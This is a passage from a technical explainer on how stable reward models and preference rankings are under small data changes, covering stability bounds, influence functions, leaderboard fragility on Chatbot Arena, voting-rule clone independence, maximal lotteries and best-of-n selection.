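With R = 1, a step size of 0.01 and one pass through the data, the bound is 0.08. More data does not reduce it at a fixed step size, because one pass always uses the differing comparison once. With a step size of 1/√n, the bound becomes 8/√n, which shrinks more slowly than the penalised fit's bound, which shrinks at a rate of 1/n.

A neural network's loss is not convex, so a step on the same comparison can push two slightly different networks further apart. If each step can increase the distance by 1%, a small difference can grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Hardt, Recht and Singer therefore require the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/t at step t. After T steps on n comparisons, their bound grows as T^q/n, where q is between 0 and 1 and depends on the step sizes and on how sharply the loss can curve. With one pass through the data, the bound shrinks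 in proportion to 1/√n if q = 0.5, but if q = 0.9, multiplying the data by 100 reduces it by only about 37%.

A large network also makes the constants hard to control. The loss can curve sharply in some directions, and nobody knows a useful worst-case limit on its slope. A squared-norm penalty no longer guarantees a single minimum. The features also change during training, so the simple bound with a fixed R does not apply.

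Large reward models may be far more stable in practice than the weak upper bound guarantees. But the proof assumes that both training runs use the same random draws, so the bound does not limit how far apart two networks can end up when developers retrain with a new seed.

### Two recent analyses of preference learning

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply uniform stability to the policy. Their dataset is a list of n prompts, and neighbouring datasets differ in one prompt. They prove that the learned policy's value, defined as expected reward minus the KL penalty, differs from the best policy's value by order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

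This does not tell us how stable reward fitting is. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every prompt and response, so their analysis has no annotators, no comparisons and no learned reward that removing a record could change. They prove that if the prompts cover every direction of feature space and there are enough of them, training recovers the true parameters exactly, with high probability. Removing one prompt would then usually change nothing. Noisy comparisons would not allow exact recovery from a finite dataset.

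The 1/√n result also assumes that the true reward is linear in fixed features. The training prompts may leave some feature directions uncovered, but the part of any response's features in those directions must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Li and colleagues also prove that gradient-based training brings the policy within order 1/√n of the best one after n² full-gradient steps or n⁴ stochastic steps. For 10,000 prompts, that would be 100 million full-gradient steps or 10¹⁶ stochastic steps. Their experiments are simulations, including some with 24 and 32 features.

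Li and colleagues find that longer training improves the bound on stability, unlike Hardt, Recht and Singer. In their setting, every point with zero gradient is equally good on the training prompts, so more steps bring runs on neighbouring datasets closer to the same value. This result depends on the linear reward and the matching form of the policy, so it may not hold for a neural reward model.

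In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) include a learned model of preferences and train a policy to avoid very bad outcomes as well as to win on average. They assume that replacing one comparison changes the preference model's risk-adjusted win rates by at most ζ, and they bound the resulting change in the policy.

They describe a ζ of order 1/n as "unrealistic in our setting". Fits with a strongly convex penalty, such as the linear reward above, typically achieve this rate. For a deep network that learns from comparisons by stochastic gradient descent, they consider 1/√n the best rate one can argue for in general. The KL penalty on the policy does not help, because it limits how much the policy changes with the preference model, not how much the preference model changes with its data.

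Making the limit ten times smaller takes ten times as much data at a rate of 1/n but a hundred times as much at 1/√n. The slower rate also makes the original high-probability bound on test loss useless, because its term with 4nβ no longer shrinks as n grows. Horwitz and colleagues instead use a 2020 result by Olivier Bousquet, Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy, which still gives a gap of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

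Horwitz and colleagues assume the 1/√n rate in their analysis and do not derive it for any particular network, so a real preference model could be more or less stable than the rate implies.

### Edits that grow with the dataset

These limits shrink with more data only if the edit stays the same size. In the linear example, adding a near-duplicate to a ranking of eight responses at one prompt changes any score gap by at most 0.16. If developers add one at every prompt, 8 of every 36 comparisons are new, and the limits add up to 2R²/λ × 8/36, or about 44, regardless of how many prompts there are. This exceeds the largest score gap the fit can produce, so the theorem no longer restricts the result.

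This limit cannot shrink to zero in general, because the change can persist. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, adding a copy of C put B ahead of A even with unlimited data. The copy raises the number of pairs from three to six, so half of the comparisons in the new dataset are new, no matter how many annotators judge each pair.

Low test loss would not reveal the problem either, because the bounds on test loss assume that test comparisons come from the same mix as the training data. With a million comparisons per pair, deleting any one would hardly change the scores, whether or not the copy is included. Each fit would also predict new comparisons from its own mix almost as well as it predicts its training data, but the two fits would rank A and B in opposite orders.

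## Which comparisons and responses move a reward model most?

In the linear example, removing any one comparison changes the scores by at most 0.02, and for most comparisons the change would be far smaller. Finding those with larger effects by retraining would take one run per comparison. An *influence function* avoids this by using the fitted model to estimate how the fit would change if one training example had slightly less weight. People extend that estimate to removing the example altogether.

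### The estimate for one comparison

Let wᵢ be the weight of comparison i in the loss. It is normally 1, and removing the comparison sets it to 0. As in the stability proof, the gradient of its loss is −pᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the preferred response's features minus the other's and pᵢ is the fitted probability of the outcome the annotator did not choose. At the best-fitting parameters θ̂, the gradients balance out:

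$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,z_i = 0$$

If wᵢ falls slightly, θ̂ has to move to restore the balance. How far it moves depends on how sharply the total loss curves, which the Hessian matrix measures:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top}$$

Differentiating the balance equation shows that θ̂ changes with wᵢ at a rate of H⁻¹pᵢzᵢ, which is the inverse Hessian times the gradient, with the sign reversed. Removing the comparison lowers wᵢ by 1, so

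$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -\,p_i\,H^{-1} z_i$$

The change in a score gap is the estimated change in the parameters multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features. A penalty on squared parameters adds a positive number to each diagonal entry of H, which keeps the estimate within the bound given by uniform stability.

The earlier example, where A won 60 of 100 comparisons with B, provides a simple check of the influence function. Removing one of A's wins lowered the fitted gap from 0.405 to 0.389, a change of −0.0168. The Hessian here is a single number, 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, and the model gives B a 40% chance of winning. The influence function therefore predicts a change of −0.4/24, or about −0.0167.

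The estimate is less accurate when many wins are removed at once. Reversing the order requires removing 21 of A's wins, which leaves A with 39 to B's 40. Adding up the individual estimates predicts 25, which is too many because each removal increases the effect of the next. If A had won only 51 to 49, removing three wins would be enough.

### Removing a whole response

Adding up the estimates for all of a response's comparisons gives an estimate of the effect of removing that response. In the earlier example with A, B and C, A leads B by 0.07. Removing C raises that lead to 0.41, an increase of 0.34, but the summed estimates predict only 0.23.

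An exact formula for a simpler model explains the shortfall. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, consider a linear regression with one coefficient β. If S is the set of removed data points, x the input and r the prediction error, then

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{s \in S} x_s r_s}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the removed points pulled on the coefficient, and the denominator is the curvature from the remaining points. Summing influence functions gives the correct numerator but divides by the curvature of the full dataset, so it underestimates the effect of removing a large group. Bradley-Terry fits have no exact formula of this kind, but dividing by the remaining curvature still improves the estimate. When C is removed, this gives an estimated increase of 0.33, very close to the true 0.34.

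With a million comparisons per pair, the summed estimate for C would still be 0.23, because C's comparisons would make up two thirds of the dataset. A large influence for a whole response can therefore reflect composition sensitivity.

### Surprising comparisons and weak links

Two parts of the formula determine which comparisons matter. One is pᵢ, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the annotator's choice. If A beats B in 95 of 100 comparisons, removing one of A's wins lowers the gap between their rewards by about 1/95. Removing one of A's five losses raises the gap by about 1/5, or 19 times as much.

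The other part is H⁻¹, which is large in directions where few comparisons constrain the scores. Suppose one group of responses contains B, another contains C, and the groups are connected only by five comparisons between B and C. If B won three of them, its fitted lead over C is 0.405. Removing one of those wins reduces the lead to zero and shifts every response in B's group by the same amount relative to every response in C's group. Removing a win from a pair within one group that has 60 wins would have about a twentieth of the direct effect and would not change the gap between the groups.

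The influence function predicts a fall of 0.333 here, but the actual fall is 0.405, so it is less accurate for the comparisons that matter most. A standard correction divides the estimate by one minus the comparison's *leverage*, which is the share it contributes to the curvature along its own direction. The leverage here is 1/5, so the corrected estimate is 0.417.

### Near-certain preferences

A small change in one preference can also greatly change the predicted preference for a pair that nobody compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) analyse this effect for the Bradley-Terry model in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. In this model, the odds of preferring A to C are the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C.

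If A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.01, the odds of A beating B are 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the model predicts 0.50. If the first probability falls by one percentage point, to 0.98, the odds become 49/99 and the prediction falls by 17 percentage points, to 0.33.

The scores show no such amplification. The gap between A and C falls from 4.60 to 3.89, and the gap between A and B falls by the same 0.70. The change looks small at first only because, when probabilities are near 1, large differences in score produce small differences in probability.

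But the estimated gap for such a pair can depend heavily on a single comparison. In 100 comparisons, win rates of 0.98 and 0.99 differ by one loss. If A beat C 99 times and lost once, removing that loss would leave no finite gap that fits the data best, whereas the influence function predicts that the gap would rise by only 1.

Near-certain preferences are common in some reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia gave the preferred response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, and an older, smaller model did so in 2%. In one case, they added a short sentence to a refusal to help poison someone. The probability that the Nvidia model gave the refusal over a clearly harmful answer fell from 0.95 to 0.44, while its probability over a third answer fell only from 0.999 to 0.982. This test changed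 the text being scored, without any retraining.

Researchers retrained language models on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, the second beat the third at a rate that varied between datasets, and no data compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences on pairs involving the third animal often jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a modest change in the data. The theory does not predict some of these jumps, so the formula is at best a partial explanation. The models learned directly from the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

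### Two votes out of 57,477

Many individually weak comparisons can together change a result. Checking every possible group is impractical because 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs, and each pair would need its own refit. *Approximate maximum influence perturbation* (AMIP), which Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager proposed in 2020, uses influence functions to find a group likely to change the result without checking every group.

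Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, apply it to leaderboards that rank language models. Their main dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. The leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry score per model and counts a tie as half a win for each. Huang and colleagues test whether model i stays ahead of model j as follows.

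1. They fit the scores to all the votes.
2. They calculate each vote's influence on the score gap between i and j. The vote may involve other models.
3. They select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. They remove these votes, refit the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed.

The test for the top five compares models in that group with models outside it, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest, and stops at the first reversal. Checking first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

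| Dataset | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Website users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Website users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | Website users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Website users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
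| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed which were in the top ten. In both of the votes that decided first place, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a much lower-ranked model. One prompt asked how to package Python code and the other asked for C++ project ideas. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge which answer a typical user would prefer, and it chose GPT-4's in both cases. The votes aren't necessarily mistakes, though, and deleting votes because they are surprising would also delete the judgements of people with unusual preferences.

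Removing votes at random had far less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times for each dataset. The Chatbot Arena leader based on user votes kept first place in 77 of these trials, and the leader in every other dataset kept it in all 100. Ordinary confidence intervals describe random variation, so they miss much of the sensitivity to which votes are removed. Even when the ranking treated models with overlapping intervals as tied, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

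Collecting more votes gives limited protection against removals if the share removed stays fixed. A lead of 5,100 to 4,900 is much better established than a lead of 51 to 49, but removing 201 of the leader's votes, about 2% of the total, still reverses it.

MT-bench was much more robust. It has 80 carefully designed questions about skills such as mathematics and writing, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. MT-bench also ranks only six models, so close contests at the top are less likely. The gap between the leaders matters. When Huang and colleagues deleted every Chatbot Arena game involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. Deleting the games of the second- to fifth-placed models raised this to 63, still only about 0.1% of the data. Nobody has separated the effects of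 the questions, the judges and the number of models.

Every reversal in the table is certain because the last step refits the scores. The method can still miss reversals, so the counts are upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed. It misses them mainly because of *masking*, where several votes have a large effect together but none looks important alone. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points in which the most influential point is not in the most influential group of three. Repeatedly removing the most influential point would also fail there. They found a fast exact search for regressions with one coefficient of interest, but it relies on their formula above, which does not hold for the Bradley-Terry model.

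### From leaderboards to reward models

Reward models are trained with the same loss used to fit these leaderboards, so upsets and weak links should matter for them too. If the reward is linear in frozen features, AMIP works as before, including the quick final refit, but with a full neural network each refit requires a new training run.

Reward data also have far fewer comparisons per item scored. Chatbot Arena has tens of thousands of votes for a few dozen scores, whereas a response in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison. A reward model generalises from similar text, so it can still score a response after all of that response's comparisons are removed. Removing them can also change the scores of similar responses to other prompts.

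The two models that swapped places at the top of Chatbot Arena had nearly equal scores, so a leaderboard that reported near-ties would have shown only a minor change. A swap between scores that close would probably have little effect on a policy trained on them. The leaderboard result is good evidence that Bradley-Terry rankings can be fragile, but it does not show that two comparisons can substantially change a reward.

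### Auditing preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to look for biased judgements. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on the result. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour flattery. They then estimated how much each comparison influenced the loss on a small trusted set, in which the preferred responses were concise or free of flattery.

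A single gradient is very large for such a model, and the Hessian is far too large to invert. Min and colleagues trained only about 42 million added parameters and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They also replaced the inverse of the average curvature with an average of simple inverses, which is a different quantity but takes much less computation.

A randomly chosen flipped comparison got a more harmful influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery. The figure was about 60% for other scoring methods, and guessing would give 50%. In the original dataset, with no added errors, reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons ranked most harmful by the length test to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

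The result depends heavily on the trusted set. When Min and colleagues took it from a different public dataset, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. They also did not compare their estimates with exact influence values, which would take too much computation at this size. The experiment shows that the scores help to find bad labels, but not that they predict how far a removal would move the reward.

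Removing harmful comparisons has produced smaller gains. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They ranked the pairs by their average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst, and retrained from the original checkpoint. The largest accuracy gain was 1.5%, from removing 10% of the data. With 1,000 test pairs, this gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant, although pruning by influence beat removing 10% at random.

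A simpler measure, which compares gradients and ignores the Hessian, was better at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the top 30% of pairs by that measure reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence functions reduced it to about 56%. The reward model's input was limited to the summaries, without the original posts, to save computation, so its scores could not reflect whether a summary was accurate. The study therefore provides little evidence about pruning pairs for a normal reward model.

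### Estimates against actual retraining

The derivation above fails for deep networks because the loss has no single minimum, training usually stops before reaching one, and the formula assumes that retraining starts from the finished model. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies the last two as large sources of error. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence in a neural network is best interpreted as how the trained model responds when an example is given more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

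Random variation makes the effect of removing a single example hard to measure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed single examples from a small network's training data and retrained it. It predicted the effect of each removal by following the example's influence through the training steps, a more elaborate method than an ordinary influence function. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation close to zero, because each example's effect was tiny compared with the differences between random seeds. A clear relationship appeared only after averaging over many seeds. Reward models would also need repeated runs, since retraining on the same data reorders many response pairs.

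Groups are easier to test because their effects are larger. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. This confirmed which sentences the model had learned the construction or fact from, and the team then checked whether three influence methods could find those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. The team also scaled all gradients to the same length, a common way to stop extreme examples from dominating, but such scores can only rank examples and cannot estimate the size of a change.

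In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran the most direct test on a reward model. They sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model with 9 billion parameters and measured how the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs covaried with the loss on a benchmark across these versions. This measure is closely related to the influence function but doesn't require a Hessian. They used the results to reweight the training pairs so that the model would rely less on length and formatting, then retrained it with five seeds.

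Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on benchmark pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the correct answer does. No comparisons were added, so changing the mix was enough to alter the reward substantially. However, about 5% of the weights were negative, and Wang and colleagues swapped the labels of those pairs.

The reweighting also made the model much worse at preferring a full answer to a refusal when the prompt touched on safety but deserved an answer. Accuracy on the easiest of these pairs fell by 44 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the reduced weight on 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the total, in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favour of a response at least twice as long. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting it to 1 and retraining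 reduced the loss of accuracy from 44 points to 13.

The estimates were useful here for choosing which pairs to reweight, but not for predicting how much the model would change. Wang and colleagues changed the pairs' weights far beyond the range where a first-order estimate should hold, and tuned the strength of the change by experiment. Calculating the estimates took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The same weights worked about as well on smaller and larger models of the same family, but on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the gain on the hard pairs was only 2.8 points. So which comparisons matter most depends partly on the model being trained.

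## If the scores are stable, are the rankings and the trained policy stable too?

Suppose two candidates score 0.51 and 0.49, and removing one data point swaps the two scores. Each score moves by only 0.02, but the winner changes. Liang and colleagues use this example to show that sorting is discontinuous, meaning that the order changes all at once as two scores pass each other.

If no score moves by more than δ, two responses are guaranteed to keep their order only when their scores differ by more than 2δ. Removing one vote from a simple count can at worst turn a lead into a tie, but it can reverse the order when scores are fitted to comparisons among many items. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the top-ranked model.

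### Returning more than k items

Liang and colleagues handle near-ties by sometimes returning more items than the user asked for. Their *inflated top-k* method takes the learned scores w and a tolerance ε. It returns item j if some list of scores v satisfies both of these conditions:

$$\lVert w - v \rVert < \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_j \ge v_{(k+1)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here v₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the (k+1)-th highest score in v. In other words, a small change to the scores would put item j clearly among the top k.

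A selection method counts as stable here if, for every dataset and all but a small share q of the possible single removals, the sets it returns before and after the removal have at least k items in common. The inflated top-k method is guaranteed to be stable in this sense whenever all but a share q of removals change the list of scores by less than ε. This holds for any data and any number of candidates.

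With two candidates and k = 1, the method returns both exactly when their gap g is below ε/√2. To be returned, the lower candidate must be able to lead by ε/√2, so the gap has to change by g + ε/√2. The shortest way is to raise one score and lower the other by half that amount each, which moves the list of scores by

$$\frac{g + \varepsilon/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

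This is less than ε exactly when g < ε/√2.

No method that treats candidates alike can use a lower threshold. Swapping the top two scores moves the list by √2·g, which is less than ε if g < ε/√2. A method that returned only the leader would then return a different candidate after the swap, so the two answers would have nothing in common. Liang and colleagues prove the general version. Their method returns exactly k items whenever any other method does, provided the other method treats candidates alike, always includes the ordinary top k, and keeps k items in common whenever the scores move by less than ε.

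In the earlier linear reward model, removing one of the 10,000 comparisons changes any score gap by at most 0.02. For two responses with scores centred on zero, this moves the list of scores by at most 0.014. If ε is just above 0.014, the method returns both responses when their gap is below about 0.01. A lead of 0.015 could still become a deficit of 0.005. The method would then return only the leader before the removal and both responses after it, so both answers would include the original leader.

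Liang and colleagues tested the method on Netflix film ratings. In each of 100 trials, they drew 1,000 users, scored 17,770 films by average rating, and removed each user in turn. The tolerance was ε = 0.01.

| k | Removals that changed the ordinary top k | Removals that left fewer than k films in common, inflated method | Average number of films returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 5.33 |
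| 20 | 12.1% | 0.9% | 21.22 |
| 100 | 39.3% | 1.2% | 103.20 |

In the worst trial for k = 20, 85% of removals changed the ordinary top 20, compared with 3.8% for the inflated method. The averages and their standard errors imply that the inflated method returned more than five films in roughly a quarter to a third of trials for k = 5, and more than 20 in over half of trials for k = 20.

A related method, the *inflated full ranking*, returns a set of possible rankings. It builds each ranking from the top down, and the next item can be any that the inflated top-1 method would return from those remaining. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 and ε = 1, either neighbouring pair can swap, but the last item can't come first. In a simulation with five items, 18% of removals changed the ordinary ranking. With the inflated method, only 1.6% of removals left the sets before and after with no ranking in common,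 and the method returned 1.76 rankings on average.

These methods protect against limited data but not against a change in the mix of candidates. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, adding a copy of C put B first even with unlimited data. With that much data, removing one data point has almost no effect, so a developer would choose a tiny ε, and the method would return only A before the copy is added and only B afterwards.

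### Near-clones in elections

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, asks whether voting rules that are independent of exact clones are also independent of near-clones. The paper measures how close two candidates are to being clones in two ways. The *deletion* measure α is the share of voters who do not rank the two next to each other. The *swap* measure is the average number of other candidates that voters place between them. If nine of ten voters rank two candidates side by side and the tenth puts them first and last among 100, the deletion measure is 0.1 but the swap measure is 9.8. With three candidates, the two measures are equal.

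Independence of approximate clones extends Tideman's requirements to such pairs. Removing one near-clone must leave the outsiders' results unchanged, and the other must take over any win by the pair. Delemazure proves that no rule can satisfy this if it follows the majority when only two candidates are left, however close the clones have to be. The proof uses an election with 2k + 1 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
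|---|---|
| k | a, b, c |
| k | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Everyone ranks b and c next to each other, so they are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so for this pair α is 1/(2k + 1), which can be as small as one likes. Each possible winner leads to a contradiction:

1. If a wins, then b must win after a is gone. But k + 1 voters prefer c to b.
2. If b wins, then c must win after b is gone. But k + 1 voters prefer a to c.
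3. If c wins, then b must win after c is gone. But k + 1 voters prefer a to b.

A weaker requirement is that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. Delemazure tests this on three rules that are independent of exact clones. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities. With three candidates and a single winner, instant-runoff voting meets the weaker requirement for α up to 1/3, and the other two meet it for every α. With four or more candidates, all three can fail it even when the clones are arbitrarily close.

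Delemazure also measured how often near-clones matter in practice. One dataset contains 2,581 groups of five people, each of whom ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. Another contains 1,070 local elections in Scotland. The table gives the share of pairs for which the strict requirement held, counting two options as near-clones if at most 20% of voters separate them.

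| Rule | Group statements, exact clones | Group statements, near-clones | Scottish elections, near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality (most first places) | 91% | 73% | 84% |

Ordinary reward fitting ranks responses by Borda score, and the Borda count does worse than the clone-independent rules. But in a group of five, one unusual ranking can decide a majority, so reversals are probably less common in large preference datasets. None of the Scottish elections contained exact clones, although many had several candidates from the same party.

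The guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood limits how far the scores move but doesn't ensure that the same response stays on top, so it is consistent with the impossibility proof. With two responses, weighted maximum likelihood gives the majority's choice the higher score, so the proof also applies to its winner. Suppose the election has 1,001 voters and every majority is 501 to 500. Then all the learned scores lie within about 0.004 of each other, and removing a candidate can change the winner even though the scores barely move.

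The two results also define closeness differently. Voters can rank two candidates next to each other and still value them very differently, but the guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood requires every annotator to value near-duplicates almost equally.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

A randomised rule could avoid sudden jumps by giving near-tied responses similar chances. The maximal lotteries mentioned earlier do this only in part. With M(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y, such a lottery p satisfies

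$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } z$$

A majority winner, like A in the earlier example, gets all the probability. When three responses form a cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the cycle that Procaccia and colleagues constructed, with majorities of 64%, 64% and 55%, the lottery gives a and c 42% each and b 15%. If an exact copy of c is added, the two copies share c's 42% and the other probabilities stay the same, whereas under ordinary reward fitting, adding the copy moved first place from a to b.

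Adding a near-clone can still cause a jump in the probabilities. In the election with 1,001 voters, if only b and c are available, c wins by one vote and gets all the probability. Adding candidate a, which all but one voter rank next to b, moves all the probability from c to a.

Adding a response can also raise another response's chance of winning. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) calls a rule *regular* if a new alternative never increases an existing one's chance of winning. Maximal lotteries are not regular. Suppose there are only two responses, a and b, and a beats b. Then b has no chance of winning. Adding a response c that beats a and loses to b, with all margins equal, raises b's chance to 1/3.

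*Random dictatorship*, which picks the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, is regular and limits the effect of near-clones. Removing one of two near-clones changes an outsider's chance of winning only through voters who rank the removed candidate first and don't rank the other near-clone second. These voters make up at most a share α, so no outsider's chance changes by more than α. Delemazure suggests looking for randomised rules with a bound of this kind. But random dictatorship requires each annotator's favourite among all the candidates, which a dataset of separate comparisons doesn't contain.

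Maximal lotteries are also sensitive to who the annotators are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models and two groups of users. English-speaking users prefer Model 1 to Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 to Model 3. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1. Within each group, every preference is 80% to 20%. If 51% of users speak English, the lottery gives Model 1 all the probability. If 49% do, it gives Models 1 and 3 49.5% each.

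Their *robust lottery* maximises the worst result over a chosen range of population mixes. If every mix is possible, it gives Model 1 a probability of 2/3 and Model 2 a probability of 1/3. This lottery wins at least 40% of the time in either group against any opponent, whereas Model 1 alone wins only 20% of the time against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. A small change in the share of English speakers no longer matters, because the lottery already allows for every share.

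Khalaf and colleagues also tested the method on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery concentrated its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over several models, and the gap between win rates on the votes used to compute the lottery and on new votes fell from about 6% to 2%.

Robust lotteries give some protection against added candidates too. Adding variants of a model does not change the other models' chances if the variants do no better than the original against any opponent. This protection does not cover a near-duplicate that does slightly better against some opponent, as a does against c in the election above. If the range contains only one population mix, the robust lottery is the maximal lottery, so the same jump occurs.

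### From scores to a trained policy

Under training with a KL penalty, a change of Δ in the score gap between two responses multiplies the odds between them by exp(βΔ). If every score changes by at most δ, one score can rise while the other falls, so the gap changes by up to 2δ and the odds by a factor of at most

$$e^{2\beta\delta}$$

For β = 10 and δ = 0.1, this is e², or about 7.4. Two equally likely responses could end up with probabilities of 88% and 12%.

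In the example with A, B and C, adding the copy of C changed the reward gap between A and B by 0.17. With β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, this lowers the odds of A against B from 2 to 0.37. With β = 1, it lowers them only from 1.07 to 0.90. The stability of the policy therefore depends on how strongly developers optimise, as well as on the stability of the reward.

Without a penalty, no such bound exists. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the best policy can jump whenever several responses tie for the highest reward. If the policy chooses evenly among m tied responses, raising one response's reward even slightly moves its probability from 1/m to 1. Xu also proves that rewarding randomness in the policy (entropy regularisation) removes the jump but makes the policy more random.

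The highest achievable reward changes only slightly when the policy jumps, but tied responses may differ in ways the reward does not measure. If a reward depends only on the final answer, a response with sound reasoning ties with one that reaches the same answer through made-up reasoning. A tiny bonus for brevity could then determine which one the policy learns to write.

### Best-of-n selection

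*Best-of-n* selection keeps the highest-scoring of n responses and needs no policy training. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score gap doesn't change which response it picks. For a KL-regularised policy, doubling the gaps has the same effect as doubling β.

A swap in the order can matter much more, however. Suppose a language model writes only A and B, each half the time, and A scores 0.01 higher. Best-of-4 returns A unless all four responses are B, so A's chance is 94%. If the two scores swap, A's chance falls to 6%. Under a KL-regularised policy with β = 10, the same swap would lower A's chance only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

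The jump is smaller when the model can write many different responses with a wide range of scores, because moving past a few neighbours hardly changes a response's rank. With n = 16, selection makes a response at the 95th percentile about 7.4 times as likely as before, or 6.3 times if it drops to the 94th.

*Soft best-of-n* chooses among the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βr). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β grows. The probabilities have the same form as the KL-regularised policy's, so the odds bound for that policy also applies when the set of responses is fixed. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that soft best-of-n approaches the KL-regularised policy as n grows, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

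Best-of-n becomes more sensitive to duplicates if it samples candidates with probabilities based on their scores instead of always picking the highest. If two candidates have equal scores, each has a 1/2 chance of being chosen, but adding a copy of one raises that text's total chance to 2/3. Under ordinary best-of-n, copying a candidate doesn't change which text is chosen, as long as a single text has the highest score.

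*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the reward model is inaccurate. The error term in its bounds is the mean squared error over the language model's responses when β is near zero, and approaches the largest squared error on any response as β grows. An edit that badly changes the score of one rare response could therefore matter under strong optimisation, even if the average change is tiny. The paper's theory and experiments also show that softening the choice helps most when the reward model is poor.

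### Forecasting the effect of a reward-model edit

The odds bound describes the worst case for two responses. To predict what a policy will actually do, one can look at which kinds of response gained reward. Let f be a feature such as length, and let Δr be the change in reward. For a small change, the formula for the KL-regularised policy gives

$$\text{change in average } f \;\approx\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

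where the covariance is over the policy's responses to one prompt. If the longer responses gained reward, the policy will write longer ones.

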